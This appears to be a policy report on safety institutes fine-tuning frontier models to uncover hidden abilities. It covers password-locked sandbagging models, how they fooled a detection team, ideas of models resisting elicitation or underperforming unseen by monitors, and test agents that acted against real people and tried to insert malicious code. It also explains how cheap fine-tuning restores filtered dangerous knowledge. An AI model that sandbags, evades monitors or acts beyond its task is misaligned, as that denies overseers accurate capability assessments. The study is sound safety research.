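| Comparison model (benign) | Reasoning | 61 | 71 | 10 | None |
| Yew (benign) | Science | 26 | 35 | 9 | None |

Wherever a model was sandbagging, training on one example raised its score above what it had achieved with the password. For Cedar, the gain also indicated fairly well how much performance was hidden, at least where that amount was large.

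Training raised Oak's hacking score by 36 points, from 28% to 64%, nearly three times the 13 points that the password had unlocked. The model that the red team had started from scored 56%, while Oak with its password scored 41%. The red team's changes had therefore probably damaged Oak by about 15 points, or hidden some ability that the password didn't unlock. The last eight points, from 56% to 64%, are close to what the original model gained from the same training. A tester without the password would have seen only the 36-point gain and couldn't have divided it into these parts.

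### Why no threshold on the gain is reliable

With tic-tac-toe excluded, treating any gain of 15 points or more as sandbagging would have classified all five models correctly, because both sandbaggers gained at least 17 points on some test and no benign model gained more than 10. In their commentary on the paper, Taylor and Bloom also think this kind of training might have been enough if the team had had more time and hadn't already been misled by other methods.

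Tic-tac-toe is an exception to the rule, because Baobab and Maple each gained more than 50 points on it without hiding anything. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the example. A careful tester might notice this and drop the test, but the same flaw would be harder to notice in a test of, say, network attacks, where one solution might reveal a trick that works on half the targets.

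The 15-point threshold also looks good only to someone who already knows which models were sandbagging. With a threshold of 10, a tester would have accused both Baobab, because of its science score, and the model that the blue team used as its trusted comparison. No threshold could have caught Cedar's sandbagging on the programming test without also flagging Baobab, since Cedar gained nine points there and Baobab gained ten on science. Cedar was hiding only four points on the programming test, which might not matter for programming but could matter for a model just below a safety threshold.

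The rule could flag a model that isn't sandbagging. Suppose the red team had damaged Oak by accident in the same way but had never locked it. Oak would have scored 41%, and the same training would presumably have raised its score to about 64%. The tester would have flagged that 23-point gain. Developers' models can have accidental weaknesses of this kind, such as trouble with an unfamiliar tool.

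### When the training example comes from another test

The team had no time to train Oak on hacking, so it trained Oak on two other tasks, a reasoning puzzle and a programming problem, and then checked whether Oak's hacking had improved. It hadn't, and the team lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging on hacking from 75% to 45%. Oak was sandbagging, so the training made the team's estimate less accurate.

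The same approach worked well with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly. Training on one science example raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. But benign models can also improve on tasks they weren't trained on. Training the comparison model on a programming example raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training it on a reasoning example did.

If a model hid only its knowledge of weapons, training it on harmless chemistry might reveal nothing and falsely reassure the tester. The tester would need at least one good example from the dangerous subject itself, which a commercial fine-tuning service might well reject. An institute may therefore need the developer to allow training on such examples.

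The game also produced evidence against relying on helpful-only models. The blue team fine-tuned the models on about 4,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests, roughly as a developer would to make a helpful-only version. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbaggers' scores didn't rise, and on most tests they fell. Hofstätter and colleagues, by contrast, recovered hidden programming ability with this kind of training. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used examples much closer to the tests. A developer would probably also train a helpful-only model more carefully, so that it lost less ability. Still, a tester can't assume that a model is no longer sandbagging because it has stopped refusing.

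### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

To find out whether a model needs stronger safeguards, a tester can train every model on a solved example and use the higher of the two scores, without deciding whether the model is sandbagging. If a benign model improves too, that is usually welcome, because its original score was too low for some innocent reason. With Oak, the tester could report 64% without learning how much of the gain the model had been hiding. The main danger is a test like tic-tac-toe, where the example gives away the answer and makes the new score too high.

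For now, Taylor and colleagues advise developers to take this approach, training models on examples from their own tests of dangerous capabilities. They treat detection as a problem for further research, and they don't ask for institutes to have the right to train models themselves.

Detection still matters, because sandbagging would be worrying whatever the model's true score. UK AISI's short summary of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, warns that a sandbagging model might be deceptive in other ways. Training a test copy also does not change the version the developer plans to release. If that version sandbags on tests, it might also do so in other work, such as safety research, and a developer that had seen only a corrected test score might not look for the cause.

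### How far to trust the game

The largest doubt is that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons. Cedar and Oak had a fixed habit of underperforming, and one example was enough to override it. A model that had developed its own goal and understood it was being tested might resist. It could perform well whenever it recognised training and fail again afterwards, though nobody tried this in the game.

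Password-locked models may also be unrealistically hard to detect. The red team had trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, so the models never had to work out when or how to fail, and their reasoning showed no sign of sandbagging. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one sandbagging model because its mistakes were obviously intentional. In 2025, Taylor and Bloom thought that reading a model's chain of thought might still catch many sandbagging models of the time. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on request without its monitors detecting it.

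The game was also small. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is far weaker than current frontier models. Only one team did the detecting, and it couldn't play again once it knew the answers. Every test had answers a computer could check, which isn't true of much of what worries governments, such as planning an attack or advising someone in a laboratory. The elicitation result is more reliable, because one example worked in every case of sandbagging and the result agrees with earlier research. The score of two out of five is much weaker evidence of what a better-prepared team could do.

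### Who would write the worked example?

In the game, Claude Opus 4 supplied the solved examples because it was much stronger than the models under test. An institute testing an unreleased frontier model usually couldn't do this, since that model might be stronger than any other the institute could use. The institute would have to get solved examples from a human expert, or find a question the model itself occasionally gets right.

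The quality of the example matters a great deal. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran some of the first experiments of this kind on smaller models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. On tasks with long answers, like writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains so little information.

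When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, training recovered only part of the hidden ability, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this casts doubt on a 2024 test in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 had been hiding an ability that the earlier model lacked, this training might have brought out only part of it.

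Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. It often recovered most of the hidden performance, but only when the locked model still got some answers right. Results were worse on mathematics, where one locked model almost never answered correctly. A model could therefore hide an ability from this method by failing every time.

These experiments also anticipated what happened with Oak. Training on a subject that Greenblatt and colleagues hadn't locked did little to unlock the others. But when they had locked several subjects, training on one of them usually unlocked the rest, even if each had its own password.

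Reasoning models pose another problem because each tends to develop its own style of working through a question, and training it on transcripts from another model or a human might disrupt that style. Its score could then fall for reasons unrelated to hidden ability. Training on the model's own occasional successes would avoid this, but a model that sandbags consistently might not produce any.

### Training models to persuade

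UK AISI has also tested how far training can raise an ability that nobody is hiding. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between participants and a control group.

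The researchers changed the weights of only the open models among those that did the persuading. They fine-tuned the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The models were about a quarter of a point more persuasive afterwards, a difference that could easily have been chance.

Another method worked better and left the persuading model unchanged. At each turn the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, called a reward model, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for the two Llama models and raised the smaller one from about six points to about nine, roughly level with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024.

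Hackenburg and colleagues did not fine-tune the closed models they tested as persuaders, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, because they said closed access made it infeasible. Instead they used the reward model to choose among 12 replies, which added only about 0.6 points on average. The replies may have been too alike for the choice to matter much.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations, presumably through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. So UK AISI staff did train a closed model in this study, but they used it as a judge, and GPT-4o was already on the market.

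The best method for increasing persuasion would therefore not have required fine-tuning access to the model under test. An institute could collect 12 replies through an ordinary API and choose among them with its own reward model. Prompting helped about as much. Telling models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling them to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made them less accurate.

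Training might be able to do more than the study found, because the researchers never used the reward model to update a persuader's weights, which would have been a more powerful kind of training. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size and differed mainly in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers got from any of their own methods on closed models and more than they would expect from using 100 times as much computing in the initial training. This suggests that a developer's training can raise persuasion in ways that outside testers haven't matched.

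### Restoring knowledge that developers have filtered out

A model may also score badly because it never learned the subject. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data. To judge this safeguard, a tester needs to know how easily someone could put the missing knowledge back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied this by training models from scratch. The researchers came from UK AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. They removed documents that seemed relevant to biological weapons from the training data, more than 8% of it in the strictest version. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did badly on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else.

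The researchers then attacked the safeguard by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the initial training, have usually failed within a few hundred steps and often within a few dozen. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it.

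*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a ten-thousand-step attack on a model of this size would cost about $50 in computing. An attacker would also need a suitable dataset and enough skill to run the training, and either could be harder to get than the money.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, tested the same safeguard on protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins, and it made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations. It barely affected performance on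 other proteins. The effect of filtering grew with model size, because larger models learn more about viruses when viral proteins are in the data but mostly can't when they are removed.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a standard AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose steeply with model size, so the safeguard might be harder to undo in much larger models, but nobody has shown this.

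Training on permitted data also recovered part of the loss. When the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it got better at predicting mutations in viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved and remained better at the task.

The results are limited as evidence about danger because Maiwald and colleagues measured how well models predict features of viral proteins, and they don't know how this relates to anyone's ability to cause harm. They also trained each model only once, and most of the effect came from a single family of viruses. They left out the cost of finding the data, which is low for proteins because most sequences are public. That cost could be much higher for data on the practical weapons knowledge that a language model might lack.

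Together with the auditing game, these studies give a rough measure of how much more training it takes to teach a model an ability than to bring out one it already has. Cedar and Oak needed only one transcript, repeated at most 64 times, while the filtered language models withstood up to 300 million tokens of training. A tester who can only send questions sees the same low score in both cases, but one who can train the model could often tell them apart. That would help a government decide whether to worry about the model as it is or about what someone could turn it into.

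### What carries over to an unreleased closed model

In all of this work, UK AISI's researchers trained open models, models they had helped to build, or a model already on sale. None of it involved an unreleased model from a leading developer. CAISI may have run similar experiments, but it has stopped publishing its research.

UK AISI has acknowledged the gap, though in general and mild terms. In its summary of the auditing game, the institute wrote that the promising methods "require more in-depth model access than is often granted to external evaluators", and that outside testing organisations can't always train the models they test. It sounded more satisfied three months earlier, when it credited OpenAI and Anthropic with giving it the access that its work on safeguards required.

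The one-example method needs less access than the blue team had. It uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which the developer could run on its own machines. The institute would need to be able to choose the example, even a dangerous one, and test copies of the model saved at several points during training. This access falls within the middle of Charnock and colleagues' three levels.

It is uncertain whether the method would work as well on a frontier model. Nobody has published a test of it on a frontier model known to be sandbagging, and building such a model would require the developer's help. Anthropic or OpenAI could password-lock an internal copy of a recent model and ask UK AISI to unlock it through a fine-tuning service. This would show whether a single example still works on a large reasoning model, and whether a human expert can write a good enough one.

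For now, the evidence for training is strongest where a model might be hiding an ability. The gpt-oss results suggest that training may add little to a helpful-only model that isn't hiding anything, and in the persuasion study fine-tuning had a smaller effect than choosing among several replies. But a tester can't know beforehand whether a model is hiding an ability. UK AISI's blue team, which had access to the weights, picked a sandbagging model as the only one safe to deploy, and corrected the mistake only after training that model.

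## Whether an institute could do it in practice: time, staff and security

UK AISI's blue team held the weights of the models it trained, had no launch deadline, and got worked examples from a stronger model. An institute testing an unreleased frontier model would have none of these advantages. It might have a week or two, and it would probably have to train on the developer's machines. If the institute prepared well, training on one worked example per test would probably fit into that time, but longer training mostly wouldn't. Theft of the model is a smaller obstacle than it seems because the institute can train a model without holding its weights, but secret training data is a harder problem.

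### How long testers have had

In their joint report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) described their time with the model only as "a limited period of access" before its release that December. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system cards, report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One developer reported a longer period, two to three weeks, to the Future of Life Institute.

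Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI had less than a quarter of that time for Sonnet 4.5. The US executive order of June 2026 calls for up to 30 days, or about 21 business days if the 30 are calendar days.

Testers spend much of a short testing window getting the model to work properly. With o1, staff at the two institutes first ran trial versions of their tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults. They adjusted their prompts and the simulated environments, then ran the full set of tests. Some problems remained, so they returned to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to add simple ways for it to recover from errors.

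The institutes may not have fixed all of o1's trouble with tools. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 79% of UK AISI's hacking tasks for technical non-experts in at least one of ten attempts, while the best older model solved 90%. On software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded 50% of the time, against 67% for the best older model. Perhaps o1 was worse at these tasks, or perhaps its trouble with tools held it back. The institutes wrote that a version better at using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests. Fine-tuning o1 on a few examples of correct tool calls might have settled the matter, because a model can usually learn a format from very little data.

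The institutes also warned that users would probably discover techniques the institutes had missed. They had spent much less on running the model than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost, so a determined user could afford more attempts. They thought more time and resources would lead to clearer conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. To fine-tune a model in that time, an institute would need to prepare its training examples and tests before the model arrived, and to have already tried out the developer's training software on an earlier model.

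### A time budget from the auditing game

UK AISI's auditing game gives a rough idea of how much staff time the training itself would take. Taylor and colleagues set time limits to imitate a real testing exercise. The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, when it couldn't train the models, and 80 for the second, when it could. The team had three or four members, so the training phase allowed 20 to 27 hours per person. The limits didn't count any time the team spent preparing its methods before it received the models.

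The 80 hours weren't enough to cover Yew or the two tool-use tests (hacking and tic-tac-toe). That left at most 12 combinations of four models and three tests, which took nearly seven person-hours each on average. This average includes time the team spent on other kinds of training, such as training the models not to refuse.

An institute would usually test one new model rather than five. At seven person-hours per test, training that model on ten tests would take 70 person-hours. The table compares the game with two possible testing windows, assuming eight-hour days.

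| | Hours per person | Team of three | Team of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, training phase | 20–27 | 80 | 80 |
| Game, both phases | 60–80 | 240 | 240 |
| One-week window | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| 20 business days | 160 | 480 | 640 |

Training on ten tests would therefore take roughly half of a small team's week. Fitting everything the institutes did with o1 into the other half, including finding faults, running the ordinary tests and writing up the results, would be possible but very tight. Over 20 business days, the same training would take between 11% and 15% of the team's time.

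Seven hours may be an underestimate. The team trained only on tests where the model answers a question or writes some code, and hacking tests take longer to run because the model works through many steps. The team also had the models on hand, so it never had to wait for a developer to start a training run. But this was UK AISI's first game of this kind, and staff would be faster next time if they had written software for the routine steps. The institute could also assign more people, though that wouldn't speed up steps that have to happen in order.

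More ambitious training would not fit into a week. When outside reviewers proposed further experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI considered only those it could finish in 14 business days, and it already had the training software and a team that knew the model. An institute might manage something similar in 20 business days if the developer's engineers helped throughout, but it would be very unlikely to cover several subjects at once.

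### What training needs that querying does not

The first requirement is good training data. Experts could write most of the solved examples before the model arrived. However, the one-example method needs a question that the model consistently gets wrong, which the institute can identify only by testing the model. It could prepare a dozen examples for each test and choose among them on the first day.

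Testing the trained copies takes much more computing than training them on one example. In the o1 exercise, US AISI let the model try 40 hacking challenges ten times each, for a total of 400 attempts of up to 100 messages each. The one-example method produces five trained copies, so testing them all in the same way would add 2,000 attempts, and another 2,000 if the testers found a fault and had to start again. The developer would have to run these copies just when it needed its computers for the launch. It could reduce the burden by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original weights unchanged, so that all the copies shared one underlying model.

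An institute could save time by running fewer tests, but its results would be less reliable. On 40 challenges, a gain of 15 percentage points is only six challenges. Suppose the trained model solves eight that it had failed before training and fails two that it had solved. If training made no difference, and each of those ten changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in nine. Such a result would be weak evidence for asking a company to delay a release. Using more challenges would require more computing and time.

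Training also works best if the model stays the same during testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that, over 20 business days, a model may change so much that the version evaluators receive is too different from the one the developer releases. If the developer sends a new version halfway through, testers who trained the old one have to train new copies before they can repeat their tests, while those who only ask the model questions can start again at once.

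Results from the earlier version would still have some use. If training on one example brought out a strong hacking ability, the finished model probably has it too, unless the developer has deliberately removed it. A low score after training is less informative, because the developer may have taught the model more since then.

### Whether the institutes have the staff

UK AISI probably has enough skilled people to do this. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the institute lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access to look for dangers in the weights of frontier models. Later that year, its staff trained and examined models with 70 billion parameters or more in the auditing game, so the point about expertise is at least partly out of date. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has recruited top technical talent into government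 despite paying less than private companies.

The UK government seems to have had fine-tuning in mind from the start. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* lists "secure methods to fine-tune systems" among the technical tools the institute's research might produce.

CAISI is in a weaker position because its budget is much smaller, though it can borrow specialists from other parts of the government. For the o1 evaluation, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Specialists like these could write very good training examples. CAISI would still need its own engineers to plan the training and interpret the results, and $10 million a year doesn't pay for many of them.

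### What a long window costs the developer

Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer window also ties up the developer's employees who have to oversee the evaluation, and that it may delay the release. Fine-tuning would probably add to the work, since someone has to set up the training and repair runs that fail. The engineers who know how to do this are probably also preparing the model for launch.

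Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and that both sides follow a common standard so they spend less time negotiating terms. Both suggestions are sensible but mostly reduce paperwork. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the burdens, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. This is a weak argument for fine-tuning, because a company that agrees to a week of queries may have done so because it judged them to be little burden.

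The institute could avoid some of the delay by starting early. If a developer spends the last month before release mainly on safeguards, the institute could fine-tune an early checkpoint during that month, though the model's abilities might change before release.

The institute could also keep training the model after release. The American agreements of 2024 covered access before and after release, and the developer of a closed model can strengthen the model's safeguards or withdraw it if later training reveals something dangerous. An institute might therefore use its week before release for training on single examples and leave reinforcement learning for the following months. This wouldn't work for a model with open weights, because the developer can't withdraw the weights after releasing them.

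### What fine-tuning adds to the security risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed public comparison of the security risks. The defence think tank RUSI published it with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. It covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators, so its ratings need some adjustment for a state institute.

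They rate a risk as high if the kind of access is the main means of causing the harm, medium if it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and low if its contribution is indirect or limited. The table gives their ratings, which they describe as indicative, for three kinds of access, with a dash where they did not consider the risk applicable. Fine-tuning belongs in the last column.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
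|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure of sensitive information | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
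| Access that continues after the test | Medium | – | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, but they rate its theft risk no higher than that of ordinary querying. Theft becomes a high risk when outsiders can read the weights, and a tester who sends training data through an interface never sees them.

The high rating for tampering mostly doesn't apply to a test before release. Hurel and colleagues have in mind an attacker who makes a lasting change to a model, such as a hidden backdoor, that affects everyone who uses it afterwards. An institute would train a separate copy that no customer would use and that the developer could delete after the test. The developer would only have to make sure nobody mixed up the two versions.

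Fine-tuning access adds a risk of harmful use, because the institute might train a copy to be unusually good at hacking or biology, with its refusals removed. Anyone who stole a tester's login could use that copy, and it could stay exposed for months if nobody remembered to close an old account. But developers already take a similar risk when they lend out helpful-only models, so the added risk comes only from the extra ability that the training brings out.

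Hurel and colleagues propose mostly ordinary security measures against these risks. Fine-tuning would take place in a sandbox isolated from other systems. Testers would log in with hardware keys, and their access would expire automatically. The developer would screen the testers and check their organisation's security beforehand, and the testers would have to report dangerous abilities within an agreed number of hours. The sandbox would deal with most tampering, but the table of protections has no row for it, even though it is one of the main reasons that fine-tuning gets such a high rating.

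A government institute should find most of these measures easier to meet than a small non-profit would, but one of them, session logging, conflicts with how UK AISI has worked. Hurel and colleagues want developers and testers to log and review each session. According to TIME, the developers agreed to keep no logs of UK AISI's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. Some researchers had worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its models to pass them. The testers agreed not to enter classified information.

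Fine-tuning would make this bargain harder to keep. An engineer fixing a failed training run may need to look at the data, and a developer has good reason to check who is using a version of its model trained for hacking. The two sides might agree to record who logged in and when, but not the training examples or the model's answers.

### Where the training could take place

An institute could train an unreleased model in four main settings, which differ mostly in who holds the weights and who can see the training data.

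| Setting | Who holds the weights | Secret training data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Developer | No | Developer's staff could see the data |
| Developer's premises | Developer | Only with cleared staff and secure machines | Testers have to work on site |
| Classified environment | Depends on the set-up | Yes | Slow to prepare |
| Institute's own machines | Institute | Yes, if the machines are secure enough | Developer loses control of the weights |

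Training through the developer's interface is the quickest option and the easiest to fit into a short testing window. Its main weakness is that the institute can't safely upload secrets. UK AISI has dealt with this in ordinary tests by asking models about harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

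That reasoning holds if the model is doing its best, but a sandbagging model might help with the harmless virus and hide what it knows about the dangerous one. Training it on harmless examples might not reveal that knowledge, just as training Oak on other subjects didn't reveal its hacking ability. Stand-ins could therefore fail when an institute has the most reason to train the model.

Secure enclaves might eventually solve the problem. These are protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner, so the developer could train a model on examples that its staff couldn't read. Charnock and colleagues think that privacy tools of this kind will probably have to become easier to run, and more efficient on very large computations, before anyone can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves also need all parties to be online at the same time.

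Working on the developer's premises makes most sense when testers need to examine the model's internals or get constant help from its engineers. Irving said in 2025 that, with the access UK AISI had then, some of the experiments needed for greater confidence in a model's safety could only take place at the labs. For simple fine-tuning, a visit would add little security, because the weights stay with the developer either way. It might save time if an engineer on site could fix a failed run in an hour. METR's three-week stay at Anthropic suggests that such visits are practical, at least for one person at a time.

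A classified environment is the best setting for training on secret material, and CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow for testing in one. But a model can memorise its training examples and repeat them later, so a copy trained on weapons secrets would have to stay secret too. The developer couldn't take it back to study, and only engineers with security clearance could help when something went wrong. Preparing the environment could also use up a short testing period unless the government had the computers and software ready before the model arrived. The risk of theft would depend on who held the model's weights.

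The institute would have the most freedom if it held the weights itself. TIME reports that the British government asked for them in 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised early access to their models, and that the companies refused. They regarded the weights as their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others. Officials dropped the request once they realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. Irving didn't rule out asking again if UK AISI built a team that needed the weights.

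The companies had some reason to be cautious. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A government institute would guard a model's weights far better than a long list of academics, but it would also be a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services. Since the institute can do most useful fine-tuning without the weights, requiring companies to hand them over as a condition of testing would probably be unwise.

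UK AISI's own security has also failed at least once. In July 2026, it discovered that AI agents in its hacking tests had acted against real people, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into someone's software, though no real-world harm resulted (UK AISI, 2026). The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing its test design, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The failure was in containing the agents, so it is only weak evidence about how well the institute would protect a developer's weights. It is more relevant to fine-tuning through an interface, because a copy trained to be better at hacking would need tighter containment.

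## Whether access should rest on agreement or on law

In most practical arrangements for fine-tuning an unreleased model, the developer would run the training on its own machines. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can refuse, or agree for one model and refuse for the next. A law could require it to run the training. No rule in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union clearly gives UK AISI or CAISI the right to fine-tune an unreleased model. The EU Code of Practice comes closest, because it gives outside evaluators a reasonable argument for such access.

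### Why agreement might work better

Developers may share more with a tester that can't fine or otherwise punish them. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, developers are reluctant to give access to the AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because it is a regulator. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, and Anthropic has told it about known vulnerabilities in its own safeguards.

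Agreements are also quicker to make than laws. UK AISI had access to some unreleased models within months of its creation. The experts who led drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter spent nine months on it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 but would not be able to demand access to models until August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

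The two sides can also revise an agreement as testing methods change. A law drafted in 2023 would probably not have mentioned raw chains of thought, which became important to testers after developers began training models to reason at length. UK AISI now reads them, though no law required it.

Supporters of voluntary access can also point out that UK AISI, without legal powers, has had deep access, including to helpful-only models, prototype safeguards and the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. But there is no public evidence that either institute has ever fine-tuned an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. Supporters could reply that the institutes may never have asked to, and the public evidence doesn't rule that out.

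### Why a legal duty might work better

A developer in a voluntary scheme can leave a tester out at any time, and the tester has no remedy. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" (quoted in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). He wanted governments to make independent safety testing mandatory.

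An institute in this position also has a reason not to press for fine-tuning access, because a developer that disliked the request could offer a shorter test next time, or none. There is little public evidence that this risk has held UK AISI back. UK AISI has been restrained in public, but that could mean either that it fears losing its access or that it is satisfied with the access it has.

A legal duty could also be fairer to developers. At present, a company that lets an institute train its model takes on extra work and perhaps a delay, while its competitors can avoid both. If the law applied to all of them, none would be at a disadvantage for cooperating. RUSI argues that without a shared standard, each company has to negotiate with governments alone, and that having one would make unreasonable demands easier to resist.

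However, a legal duty might make developers less generous in other ways. A company that now offers UK AISI weekly meetings and specially built test versions might provide only what the law required. A right to train models is also of little use without staff who can do it. The experts who led work on the EU Code's safety chapter thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff, and that it should recruit them by following the example of UK AISI, which has no regulation to enforce.

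### How voluntary access fared in 2026

UK AISI's access seemed fairly secure in the first half of the year. In April it published an evaluation of a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos. On 8 July Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that UK AISI was already getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

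By then the US government had shown that it could interrupt access. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. According to RUSI, Anthropic cut off every customer because separating foreigners from Americans was too difficult. The order's wording would have covered most of UK AISI's staff, though it was not aimed at the institute. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so if it had lost access, it had regained it by then.

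The Financial Times reported that Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first, and that British officials feared American AI companies were becoming more protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, but its launch announcement suggests a possible reason. The model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and the company was working with the US government to extend access to others. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the announcement and adds that Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access, so evidence for it no longer depends on the Financial Times's anonymous sources.

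The British government responded mildly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the previous week.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI's early access to Astra fits that policy only if American officials had tested Astra first.

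Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. Neither company had confirmed the story when the article came out.

The White House's request seems to have lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters repeated the report (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026) but got no immediate response from the companies or President Trump's representatives. The reversal is therefore less well established than the request, which a British official had confirmed.

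The frontier models released in November should have shown whether the old arrangement had returned, but there seems to be no public report of whether UK AISI had access to any of them before release. The lack of a report isn't evidence of another refusal, because the British government doesn't comment on the institute's access to particular models, and test results sometimes appear weeks after a launch.

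Commentators disagreed about how much the September decisions mattered. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such decisions. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may therefore see foreign institutes that depend on early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad.

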